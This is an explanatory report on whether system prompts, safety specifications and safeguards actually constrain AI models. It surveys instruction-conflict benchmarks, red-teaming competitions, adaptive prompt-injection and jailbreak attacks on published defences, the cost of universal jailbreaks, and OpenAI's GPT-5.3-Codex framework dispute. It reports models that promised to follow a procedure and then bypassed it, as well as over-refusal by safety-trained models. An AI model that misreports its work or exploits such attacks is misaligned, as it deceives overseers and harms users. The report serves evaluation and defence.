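A business's system prompt and a customer's request can conflict without bad intent on either side. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) contains 2,323 tests of conflicting instructions and 365 controls without a conflict. In one group of tests, the system prompt sets a rule, such as a ban on the word "example". The user either asks the model to break the rule or makes a request that could lead it to do so, such as one for "a couple of examples".

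Across 32 configurations, models complied with the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time on average. They kept to the user's request only 69.6 per cent of the time when material fetched by a tool contained a contrary instruction, which is a common route for attackers. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent, so the same instruction could be a fairly dependable control in one product and a very weak one in another.

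The scores do not directly measure safety. Under the strictest wording, a model passes only if it follows the rule and also gives a scripted refusal, so a model that declined in its own words would fail. Many of the tests concern wording or format. But among the rules in system prompts, models did worst on limits on which tools they may use. That is a more serious weakness than using a forbidden word, because an agent can use tools to send a message or place an order.

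A system prompt usually comes first in a conversation and has a special role in the conversation's format. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) separates the effects of position and role, using 14 open-weight models and almost 1.9 million replies. An instruction's position, its role and the boundaries between messages all affected which instruction prevailed. In conflicts with a clear winner, only OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in the system message most of the time. In tasks using tools or writing files, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a labelled user message at the start of the conversation.

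If this holds for commercial models, putting a safety rule where regulators expect to find it could weaken the rule. It may not hold, because companies add their own instructions and processing to the models they host. Moving the policy also changed its position relative to the tool descriptions, which the conversation formats place in or next to the system message.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, of eight models, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some favoured neither. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the system prompt had a stronger effect on larger models, which suggests that some failures in small models will not appear in the largest ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, which usually followed the user, the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity which instruction would prevail, and they raised compliance with the system prompt from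 13 to 53 per cent by altering that activity. This part of the study covered one model and four conflicts. All the conflicts concerned format, wording or style, so it remains unclear whether safety rules work the same way.

### Rules about how to do the work

Some rules govern the procedure a system follows. A bank might require an agent to open every document in a case separately, because a summary of the whole batch could miss a forgery. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested this kind of rule by giving six models 50 files that they could read one at a time or all together with a batch tool. Shin then compared what each model wrote with the log of the tools it had used.

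Under the default prompt, no model read the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then bypassed it in all ten of its sessions. Shin calls this difference between stated and actual compliance the "compliance gap", and argues that it is inevitable when developers reward a model's text without observing its actions.

A rate of exactly zero for six models from five companies is surprising, but the wording of the prompt may explain it. Shin gives the default prompt as "check these files". If that was the whole instruction, it didn't require reading files one at a time, so the models broke no rule by using the faster tool. Claude's promises suggest that the rule did appear somewhere in the session, but the description of the prompts doesn't make this clear.

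Compliance rates changed sharply with small changes in wording. When the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models complied at rates of 90 to 100 per cent, but Llama 3.3 reached only 10 per cent and GPT-4o never complied. Three models complied fully when the prompt mentioned a next-day deadline, even though a deadline should encourage shortcuts. A single mid-session correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions that began with the default prompt. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to promise one thing and do another.

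Removing the batch tool raised compliance from zero to about 75 per cent. This is unsurprising, since the models no longer had the tool, but it is useful in practice because a company that can block a forbidden action in software does not have to rely on a model to follow a written instruction.

Compliance also differed between tasks. Models recorded reasons for their decisions in 97 per cent of sessions when told to, but followed an instruction to find and mask personal data before analysing it in only 4 per cent. The masking task had no batch tool, so a convenient shortcut can't explain the failures. Shin attributes the difference to human raters, who reward detailed reasons but never see whether a model performed the steps in the right order. This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because they compared tasks without varying the training.

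Shin also claims that nobody can reliably detect the gap from text alone. Nine people who saw only the models' replies failed, by majority vote, to identify any of 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have identified about five, so the raters seem to have been too suspicious as well as poorly informed. AI judges averaged 40 to 53 per cent accuracy, better than chance, so the replies did contain some evidence. The accompanying mathematical proof defines the gap as the part of a model's behaviour that its text does not predict, which makes it true almost by definition that the text cannot reveal the gap.

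All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Shin's method is more useful than the headline figure. An evaluator checking whether an agent followed a procedure should read the log of its actions and not just the agent's own account.

### Training a model on the rules

Developers can improve compliance by training models on realistic conflicts. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 further system prompts and used a model to write about ten user messages for each, half compatible with the prompt and half conflicting with it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first on good answers and other conversation data, then on pairs that each contained a better and a worse answer. Its score on the handwritten tests rose from 47 to 67 per cent.

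They also tested whether examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, would distract the model from its system prompt. The model's score fell from 62 to 29 per cent after the first stage of training, then rose to 81 per cent after the second. The model apparently needed to learn from bad answers as well as good ones, so a developer's statement that it "trained the model on the policy" is weak evidence that the training worked.

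Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant parts of a written safety specification and reason about them before answering. The model learns the specification during training, so the text does not have to appear in each prompt. OpenAI reported that the method made its o1 models harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests. This is a better way to use a written rule than pasting it into a prompt, because the model is trained to apply the rule to particular cases.

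Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A small coursework experiment compared RealSafe-R1, whose safety training drew on deliberative alignment, with a related DeepSeek model that had little safety training but received safety instructions in its system prompt. With a suitable prompt, the second model's refusal rate for toxic requests came within 5 per cent of RealSafe-R1's. RealSafe-R1 wrongly refused nearly all of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one for a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter, while the prompted model refused about half as many.

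RealSafe-R1 is therefore easy to beat on over-refusal. The two models also had different underlying designs, and the experimenter ran each test only three times, with results that varied a lot. The results are best read as evidence that a good prompt can outperform clumsy safety training in ordinary use, but they don't establish whether it would still do so under attack.

The best prompt also depended on the model, which counts against approving a prompt separately from the model that will use it. On the harmless requests that sound dangerous, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest wrong refusals when given a list of general principles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fewest when given a list of specific rules.

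### Instructions for a team of agents

Companies increasingly divide a job between several agents, each with its own instructions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The written goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could achieve both, so the result showed which goal the agents had put first.

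Teams of agents produced less safe programs than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence about how a team will behave on another task.

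Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. In one version, the project manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with every programmer. In another, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, averaged across the models, these measures had the following effects:

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
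|---|---|
| Safety specification | 15 percentage points |
| Named safety lead | 26 points |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The specification alone helped inconsistently across models, and the combination was the most reliable. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close it either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

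Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix the problems they found. On the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage. The written specification seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious within its own part of the job, and it hardly changed how often agents tested the program. The safety lead made one agent responsible for checking the whole program.

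The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. An AI model labelled the agents' behaviour already knowing how each run had turned out, which could exaggerate the connection between behaviour and outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The connection was also weaker on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. Still, the experiments are unusually direct evidence that a written safety document can improve what a system produces, and that it works better when one agent is assigned to enforce it.

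### Specifications that ask for the impossible

Even a perfectly obedient model could not have met all the sepsis goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a budget averaging $1,000 per patient would pay for treating only 14 people, half of those with sepsis. The news task had a target of 5 million views, but the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million in total. The researchers chose these goals deliberately, but a company could write similar ones by accident and leave its model to choose between them without guidance.

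Simple arithmetic can expose a contradiction between numerical goals, but conflicts between principles are harder to find, partly because a long specification has so many pairs to check. Shin cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that conflicts inside a developer's specification undermine compliance by its own models. Evaluators can test for such conflicts by writing requests that set two principles against each other and running each request many times. If the answers keep changing, the specification may need to state which principle comes first.

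SpecEval, a 2025 benchmark by Ahmed, Klyman and Zeng, tested models against their developers' published specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. A gap can mean the model broke a clear rule or the rule was unclear. If several people judging the same answers disagree, the rule probably needs rewriting before the model is trained further.

Developers often use AI judges for such tests because people cannot read enough answers. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that these judges tend to prefer answers that follow the user and violate the system prompt. On a set of simple conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who relied on such a judge could reward behaviour that the specification forbids. Mu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving their judge a list of the rules that applied to each prompt, and its verdicts matched theirs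 94 per cent of the time.

### What makes a written instruction effective

Specific rules are more likely to change a model's behaviour. An explicit ban on batch reading worked for most of the models Shin tested, while a general request to check the files did not. In the coursework experiment, the DeepSeek model wrongly refused more often when a few sentences told it to be helpful, honest and harmless than when it was given detailed principles or rules. The larger commercial models did not show this difference.

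But each rule added to a prompt can make a model follow the others less reliably. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of an adventure game and added between one and 20 rules that told the model to output certain text under certain conditions. The rules did not conflict, and no user tried to get around them. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. Newer models can probably handle more rules, since o3-mini already did better than GPT-4o. A company that adds a sentence to its prompt after every incident should still retest the old rules along with the new one.

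Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. When Mu and colleagues spread examples of an unrelated task over several turns, adding more examples made the model more likely to abandon its system prompt. Adding more examples did not have this effect when they were all in a single message. An evaluator who asks only one question per conversation could therefore overestimate how reliably a model follows a rule in longer ones.

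For the weapons rule, the most promising approach is a short text that identifies the dangerous substances and the kinds of help to withhold, and gives this restriction priority over being helpful. The developer should train the model on borderline requests, including examples of bad answers, and test it late in long conversations with the product's other instructions in place. If the model refuses just as often when the rule is removed from the system prompt, the rule adds no measurable protection.

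## Adversarial tests of safeguards

Red-teaming adds attackers who try to get around the instructions, which most of those experiments lacked. Its results therefore depend on the attackers as well as the safeguard.

### What a red-team result measures

A test needs a target behaviour that testers can recognise. For the weapons rule, "helps with weapons" is too loose, while "gives a usable method for making one of the nerve agents on this list" would let two people agree about most answers. The developer should also state what the testers know and what they can access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access. Attackers with the most access can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. Those with less can only send prompts, but they also see the probability the model assigned to each possible output. Those with the least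 see only the final text, as a customer would. Knowledge of the defence is separate from access, because someone with a customer's access may still have read the paper that explains how the filter works.

The testers also need an attack budget and a judge, usually another AI model, to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Judges make errors and can differ in strictness. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, counted an attack as successful if at least two of three AI judges rated it so. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), requires four out of five. A borderline answer could count against the safeguard under one rule but not the other.

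The same test can still produce very different headline numbers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the company Gray Swan AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others, describes a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their deployment policies. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, in 44 simulated scenarios, including one where a medical assistant had to keep patients' records private. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they got immediate feedback on each attempt. AI judges made the first decision, and human experts heard appeals.

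A vendor and a critic could truthfully quote very different attack success rates from the same results, depending on the measure. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused over 62,000 policy violations, so about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. The organisers' measure, which divides successes by user sessions, averaged 12.7 per cent. Measured by targeted behaviours, the success rate was 100 per cent, because participants got every model to violate its policy at least once on each one.

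The average also combines routes of attack with very different success rates. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, while attacks placed in material that the agent read as part of its work, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1 per cent. A company that tested only the chat window would have missed the route to which its product was more vulnerable.

Prizes depended on the number of successful attacks, so participants had a reason to repeat whatever worked, and the 62,000 violations do not represent 62,000 separate weaknesses. The models are also old now, so the more lasting finding is probably how well the attacks transferred between models. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their policies on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours with one attempt per behaviour,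 and most did so on nearly all behaviours with ten. An attacker can therefore reuse an attack without the skill needed to find it.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Replaying old attacks is a fixed test, because nobody adapts the attacks to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how much this misses by adaptively attacking 12 published defences. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. An adaptive attacker tries something, sees how close it came to working, and revises the more promising versions. The researchers automated this process in three ways and held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They chose the method they expected to work best against each defence and checked the successes by hand.

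| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters what goes in or comes out | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check for tampering | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
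| Runs a hidden check for tampering | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are the closest of these to a written safety rule. Both are meant to stop an agent from following malicious instructions in material it reads. Spotlighting marks off part of the text and tells the model how to treat it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attacks from a standard benchmark's fixed list had success rates as low as 1 per cent, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. Human participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

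Suppose a regulator had required agents to keep attack success below 5 per cent on a recognised benchmark. Both defences could easily have passed and been accurately certified as compliant. But an attacker who had studied the product for a while could still have succeeded in about 19 out of 20 targeted tasks. The certificate could even increase the harm if a customer relied on it to give the agent access to email or payments.

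Lowering the pass mark from 5 per cent to 1 would not have helped. The people who wrote the attacks on the list had never seen the defence, so the score measures how well it handles existing attacks that were not designed to beat it. Developers also often use known attacks to design and train a defence, which gives them much the same advantage as a Chinese provider has when it trains its chatbot on its own question bank. European regulators made a similar mistake with diesel cars when they kept lowering the emissions limit without changing the test.

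An automated adaptive test can also miss weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every one. The comparison favoured the people because hundreds of them competed against one program, but real products also face hundreds of people.

Nasr and colleagues set out to measure the worst case, so they assumed attackers with a lot of computing power. They tested each defence separately, and most of the defences came from academic papers rather than commercial products. They still think filters are worth using because they stop some unskilled attackers. A defence that fails 95 per cent of the time against a determined attacker may still prevent much casual misuse, but it should not be called robust.

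### Trying again, and trying something else

Two papers from November 2026 help explain why fixed tests are so generous. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested defences on two small models that anyone can download, using 300 harmful behaviours. The fixed test allowed one prepared prompt per behaviour. In the adaptive test, another AI model wrote the attacks and had up to ten attempts. The figures are the percentage of behaviours on which the attacker succeeded:

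| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Safety reminder after the user's message | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered defence | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Llama, attackers given ten attempts beat Spotlighting almost twice as often as they beat the safety reminder. The fixed test cannot distinguish the two defences, and a buyer might reasonably choose Spotlighting because its score is slightly better. Fixed tests can therefore misrank defences, which is more serious than inflating their scores. If the tests exaggerated every defence by the same amount, regulators could still use them to rank products.

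Most of the increase came from repeated attempts rather than from reading the model's replies. On a sample of 100 behaviours, Bayoumi and colleagues hid Qwen's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still beat the layered defence on 41 behaviours, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. So even a fairly crude requirement to allow several varied attempts would catch much of what a one-shot test misses. It would also be affordable, since attacking one behaviour took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card and the eight full adaptive runs took about 165 hours. Testing a much larger commercial system would cost more, but its developer also has far more money.

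The layered defence helped. It adds instructions before the model answers, then has the same model review its answer in a fresh context without the attacker's message. Almost all of its advantage over a single layer came from the review, while adding a second set of instructions to the first achieved little. The layered defence also increased over-refusal. On harmless questions designed to sound dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. Ordinary users would see much lower rates, because few of their questions sound dangerous.

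*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Its 360 test pages contained deceptive content meant to make an agent download a file, enter a password or grant a permission. Adaptive attacks, which could be revised over up to ten rounds, succeeded about 92 per cent of the time on average across the defences. Adapting the pages made the biggest difference against a detector called SnapGuard. When agents could read a page's code as well as its image, attackers beat SnapGuard in 15.9 per cent of runs with fixed pages and 80.6 per cent with adapted ones.

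Most of the other defences had already failed on the fixed pages, so the 92 per cent average is a poor measure of how much adaptation added. The choice of fixed pages mattered more for those defences. Several of them had cut the success rate to almost zero on an older set of attacks that stated their malicious purpose openly. A developer could have reported near-perfect protection or almost none, depending on which fixed test it used.

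Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and the attack success rate fell to zero. They compared this with the detector's earlier score on the fixed pages, so the result does not show what would happen if attackers adapted to the new detector. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 39 to 77 per cent of harmless pop-ups from the same benchmark, up from about 1 per cent, and few people would keep using an agent that stopped that often.

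### Evidence that safeguards can improve

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of malicious requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first system took an expert ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second took over seven hours of expert work and a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

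AISI credits the additional layers that several companies have put around their models, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers are an encouraging example of a written rule becoming a safeguard that hinders attackers, though this took several rounds. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, attacked successive versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic then changed the design.

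The 40-fold improvement compares two systems in the most heavily defended area, so it is a poor guide to the industry. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the effort needed to bypass safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Safeguards seem to improve when a company spends time and money on them, so a requirement could plausibly improve them.

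More recent tests show that cyber safeguards can still be broken in hours rather than weeks. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI had reported. Because these results concern cyberattacks, they don't show whether progress on biological safeguards has slowed.

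OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, improved further on the company's own tests. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Some of this gain may come from the choice of prompts. Attacker models wrote OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), which would put the older model at a disadvantage. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of those prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

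The system card is more useful where it states the attack budget. In one set of tests, attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt in the budget. Gray Swan also tested whether malicious instructions in files and web pages could redirect the model. Its 1,810 attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios within 15 attempts, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, the attacks came from earlier competitions and had not been adapted to Astra. OpenAI reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of queries in its own tests of similar attacks. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about two successes.

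OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters used in the product. Those filters work in two stages. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about dangerous subjects, and a second model reads those conversations and blocks harmful answers. The filters should make the product harder to attack than the model alone, although the second model can act only on conversations that the classifiers pick out. Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned an early design for a related reason. A classifier decided which prompts needed protection, and the 116 harmful prompts that it cleared as safe accounted for 73 per cent of successful attacks. OpenAI reduces this risk by using more than one classifier, any of which can send a conversation to the second model.

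In biology, Astra gave safe responses to 99.8 per cent of the most severe test requests, up from 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 2.2 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1.1 per cent. OpenAI warned that the extra cybersecurity checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

Independent tests support the view that the best models now handle old attacks well. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* tested both models on 7,826 harmful requests and found that they almost completely resisted fixed methods of disguising a request. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. A fixed test may therefore become less informative as safeguards improve, because the strongest products will all score close to 100 per cent.

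### If every safeguard fails, what should a test measure?

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Every product would therefore fail a rule that no attack may succeed, so a regulator could not use the rule to tell careful developers from careless ones. Developers could also fairly object that the person most likely to misuse a chatbot does not have unlimited time and computing power.

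Nasr and colleagues justify generous attack budgets by saying they wanted to find out whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Computer security has long used this standard, and it is appropriate when a developer claims that a defence is robust. A cipher is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, whereas a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors offers no comparable protection.

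A safety rule can aim more modestly to make an attack too expensive for most would-be attackers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak methods, then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

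An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every area cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These figures distinguish the four models clearly, which a record that all of them can fail would not. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard containing only defences that some developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

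The cost of defeating a safeguard still depends on the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's toolkit, but before launch, AISI's experts had broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards within hours. OpenAI had repaired the specific weaknesses they found by the time of release, which may explain some of the difference, and the attackers' skill probably explains some too. FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. A cost to defeat therefore needs the same description of the attacker's skill, knowledge and access as a success rate does.

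The cost of an attack can also fall suddenly. If one person spends $14,000 developing an attack and then publishes it, everyone else can use it for almost nothing until the developer fixes the weakness. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make hours of expert work a less reliable measure of how hard a system is to attack. The developer's response time also matters, because an attack that stops working the next day is much less useful to someone planning a long project. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

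This delay could matter a great deal for the weapons rule. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems at many stages, so a single successful answer is less dangerous than continued access. Refusals, blocks and account bans can each make the work harder, even if none of them is perfect. But someone attacking an agent with access to a bank account may need to succeed only once, so even a low success rate per attempt offers little protection unless the system also limits how often an attacker can try.

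AISI makes a broader case for imperfect safeguards. Building a model with a given capability gets cheaper over time, so poorly protected models will eventually match today's best. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. But the delay depends on the least protected model that has the capability. An attacker who would have to spend $14,000 to attack one model can spend $58 on another if it is good enough for the purpose.

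## Deployed systems and incidents

Adversarial tests measure how well a safeguard works while it is running, but it may not be, because companies turn safeguards off for internal tests, change them after release, and decide for themselves when a written rule requires a safeguard.

### Matching a test to a product

To tell whether a published safety test covers the chatbot they are using, people need to know which version the developer tested, which version is answering them, and what kind of change would lead the developer to test again. None of the 13 providers reviewed in *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* publishes all three.

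The same study includes four small experiments on live services. One looked at replies that steer a user towards safety without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared services offering DeepSeek V3, a third compared languages within one service, and the last repeated the same prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied in each case, but the experiments could not identify the cause. A different answer on day 30, for example, could come from a new model, a new filter or a change in hosting. The results are therefore good evidence that one test cannot represent every version of a service, but weak evidence that any company weakened a safeguard.

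Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine developers and seven hosting companies. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, so a lack of testing is not the main problem, but eight of the nine identify the tested model only loosely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" without linking them to any of the dated versions that customers choose between. Anthropic came closest to solving this by stating that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers still have only Anthropic's word that the system answering them has the same weights, prompt and filters as the one it tested.

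A model's name does not reliably identify the system a customer gets. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own developer interface does not apply that filter. An inspector testing the weapons rule through Azure could therefore credit the model with a refusal that came from Microsoft's filter. *The name is not the model* reports a separate test in which safety results for one model name differed across hosting routes, though this does not establish that the hosts served different weights or deceived anyone.

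Evaluators can test the live product instead of relying on documents, but a developer's terms of service may discourage this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting outside benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five ban uses that compete with the developer. Those bans could plausibly cover some benchmarking, so the count of six depends on reading them broadly.

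The technical obstacles seem smaller. The hosting company Replicate labels each model version with a code that changes if the version's contents change, and it keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the code can later confirm that a version is identical to the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public information and a single scorer, though a co-author checked the evidence. Some developers may keep records that connect their tests to their products, and a regulator with access to those records could match tests to products when outsiders can't.

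### Compressed copies

Researchers can isolate the effects of compressing a model by running the full and compressed copies on the same prompts. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, did this with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B at precisions from 16 bits per weight down to about two, and also tested a 1-bit model derived from Qwen. One test used 320 requests for advice, stories and posts, divided equally between eight languages. In the other, the models continued 160 articles that opened with a stereotype.

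In the article test, the full version of Qwen challenged, corrected or declined to continue the stereotype in 86 per cent of its answers, and Gemma did so in 63 per cent. Compression to about four bits changed these rates by less than five percentage points, but at 2.8 bits and below they fell by 25 to 54 points. Some of this drop occurred because Qwen's most compressed copies broke down and often just repeated the opening they were given. But the 1-bit model and the most compressed Gemma endorsed the stereotype 20 and 17 points more often, respectively. In the eight-language test, the same two models challenged stereotypes 12 to 13 points less often but endorsed them only slightly more often.

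Standard safety checks gave little warning of this. The 1-bit model still refused 98.8 per cent of directly harmful requests, and its clearest decline on the short checks was about 8 points, on a multiple-choice bias test. In an August essay, Ferrara wrote that the safety checks "keep passing" after compression. The current version of the paper supports a narrower claim, that the checks flag the worst copies, but through small changes in other behaviours. The measured size of the effect also depends on the AI judge. One judge found that Gemma's rate of challenging stereotypes fell by 28 points, and another found a fall of 10.

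These results are fairly reassuring for the weapons rule. Qwen kept refusing direct requests at every compression level where Ferrara checked this, while the most compressed Gemma's refusal rate was about 6 points lower. The tests did not include attempts to get around the refusals, so heavily compressed copies still need adversarial testing.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without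 these safeguards, and so had broken its duty under California's SB 53 to follow its own framework.

OpenAI replied that the rule did not apply. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards for internal use only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

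But OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. The exemption therefore depended on long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. OpenAI also said that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment. The two sides mostly agree about which safeguards were running but disagree about whether the framework required more.

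Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. In OpenAI's favour, it published its interpretation, and its monitoring gave some evidence that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. Nobody has shown that the disputed omission caused harm. According to Nolan, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

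OpenAI wrote the rule and then interpreted it when the stricter reading would have been burdensome to follow. Under Braithwaite's system of approved company rules, an official might have asked for the autonomy condition and a test for it before any model reached the threshold.

The framework's safeguards against misuse by customers were much easier to check because OpenAI described and tested them. They included the kind of two-stage filter that OpenAI later used with GPT-6 Astra. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the second stage, which decides what to block, and found six universal jailbreaks and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. AISI needed about ten hours to develop another universal jailbreak, which succeeded on 78 per cent of the test requests with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided that it could still release the model because it had other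 layers of protection and would patch the weaknesses.

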